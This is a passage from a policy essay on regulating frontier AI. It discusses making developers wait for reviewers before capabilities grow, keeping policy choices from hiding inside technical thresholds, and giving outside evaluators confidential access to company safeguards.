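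If capabilities would outgrow a rule before reviewers could finish, a review schedule alone cannot solve the problem, and the developer has to wait for the review. A law that rarely changes can require this in general terms by forbidding developers to increase capabilities beyond a set amount until reviewers approve the next step. Fast capability growth is therefore an objection only to schedules that bind reviewers but not developers.

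A rule that makes a developer wait is harder to carry out than to write. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that nobody yet knows what pacing AI would mean in practice, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed method if experts don't prepare a better one. A growth limit needs a measure that companies can't easily game, and they are still arguing about whether perplexity is one. Such a limit also does little about developers abroad or companies that don't disclose what they are training.

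### Would the real decisions disappear from view?

A legislature can spend a year debating a law's purpose, while an official or a company engineer chooses the number or test that puts it into practice in an afternoon. EU financial law tries to prevent this by requiring that technical standards contain no policy choices. That is hard to achieve. Raising the derivatives threshold from €3 billion to €4 billion, for example, changed which companies had to comply.

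Leaving the number in a statute doesn't guarantee a public decision either. If legislators never revisit it, the law may cover fewer of the dangerous models each year, without a vote or public explanation. If an official has to propose a new number every year, people at least have a proposal they can object to.

The danger of hidden decisions is greatest when a seemingly technical change affects who must obey the law or how much it protects the public. Such changes should automatically move up a layer and require consultation and published reasons. When a numerical threshold changes, the agency could also estimate which kinds of model the law would start or stop covering. Legislators could keep the power to block a change within a fixed period, as they can in the EU.

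Companies can't publish everything, because a full description of a biological-weapons filter would help people get around it, but someone outside the company still has to see the details. Amodei's evaluators could do this with roughly the access of an employee, provided they could report to a regulator with the power to act. They could publish whether a new safeguard is stronger or weaker than the old one without revealing how it works.

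The public would then have to trust a small group of specialists, many of whom may have worked for the companies or hope to. Rotating evaluators and disclosing their financial interests would reduce that problem but not remove it, so there is good reason to delegate only the parts that can't wait for a legislature.
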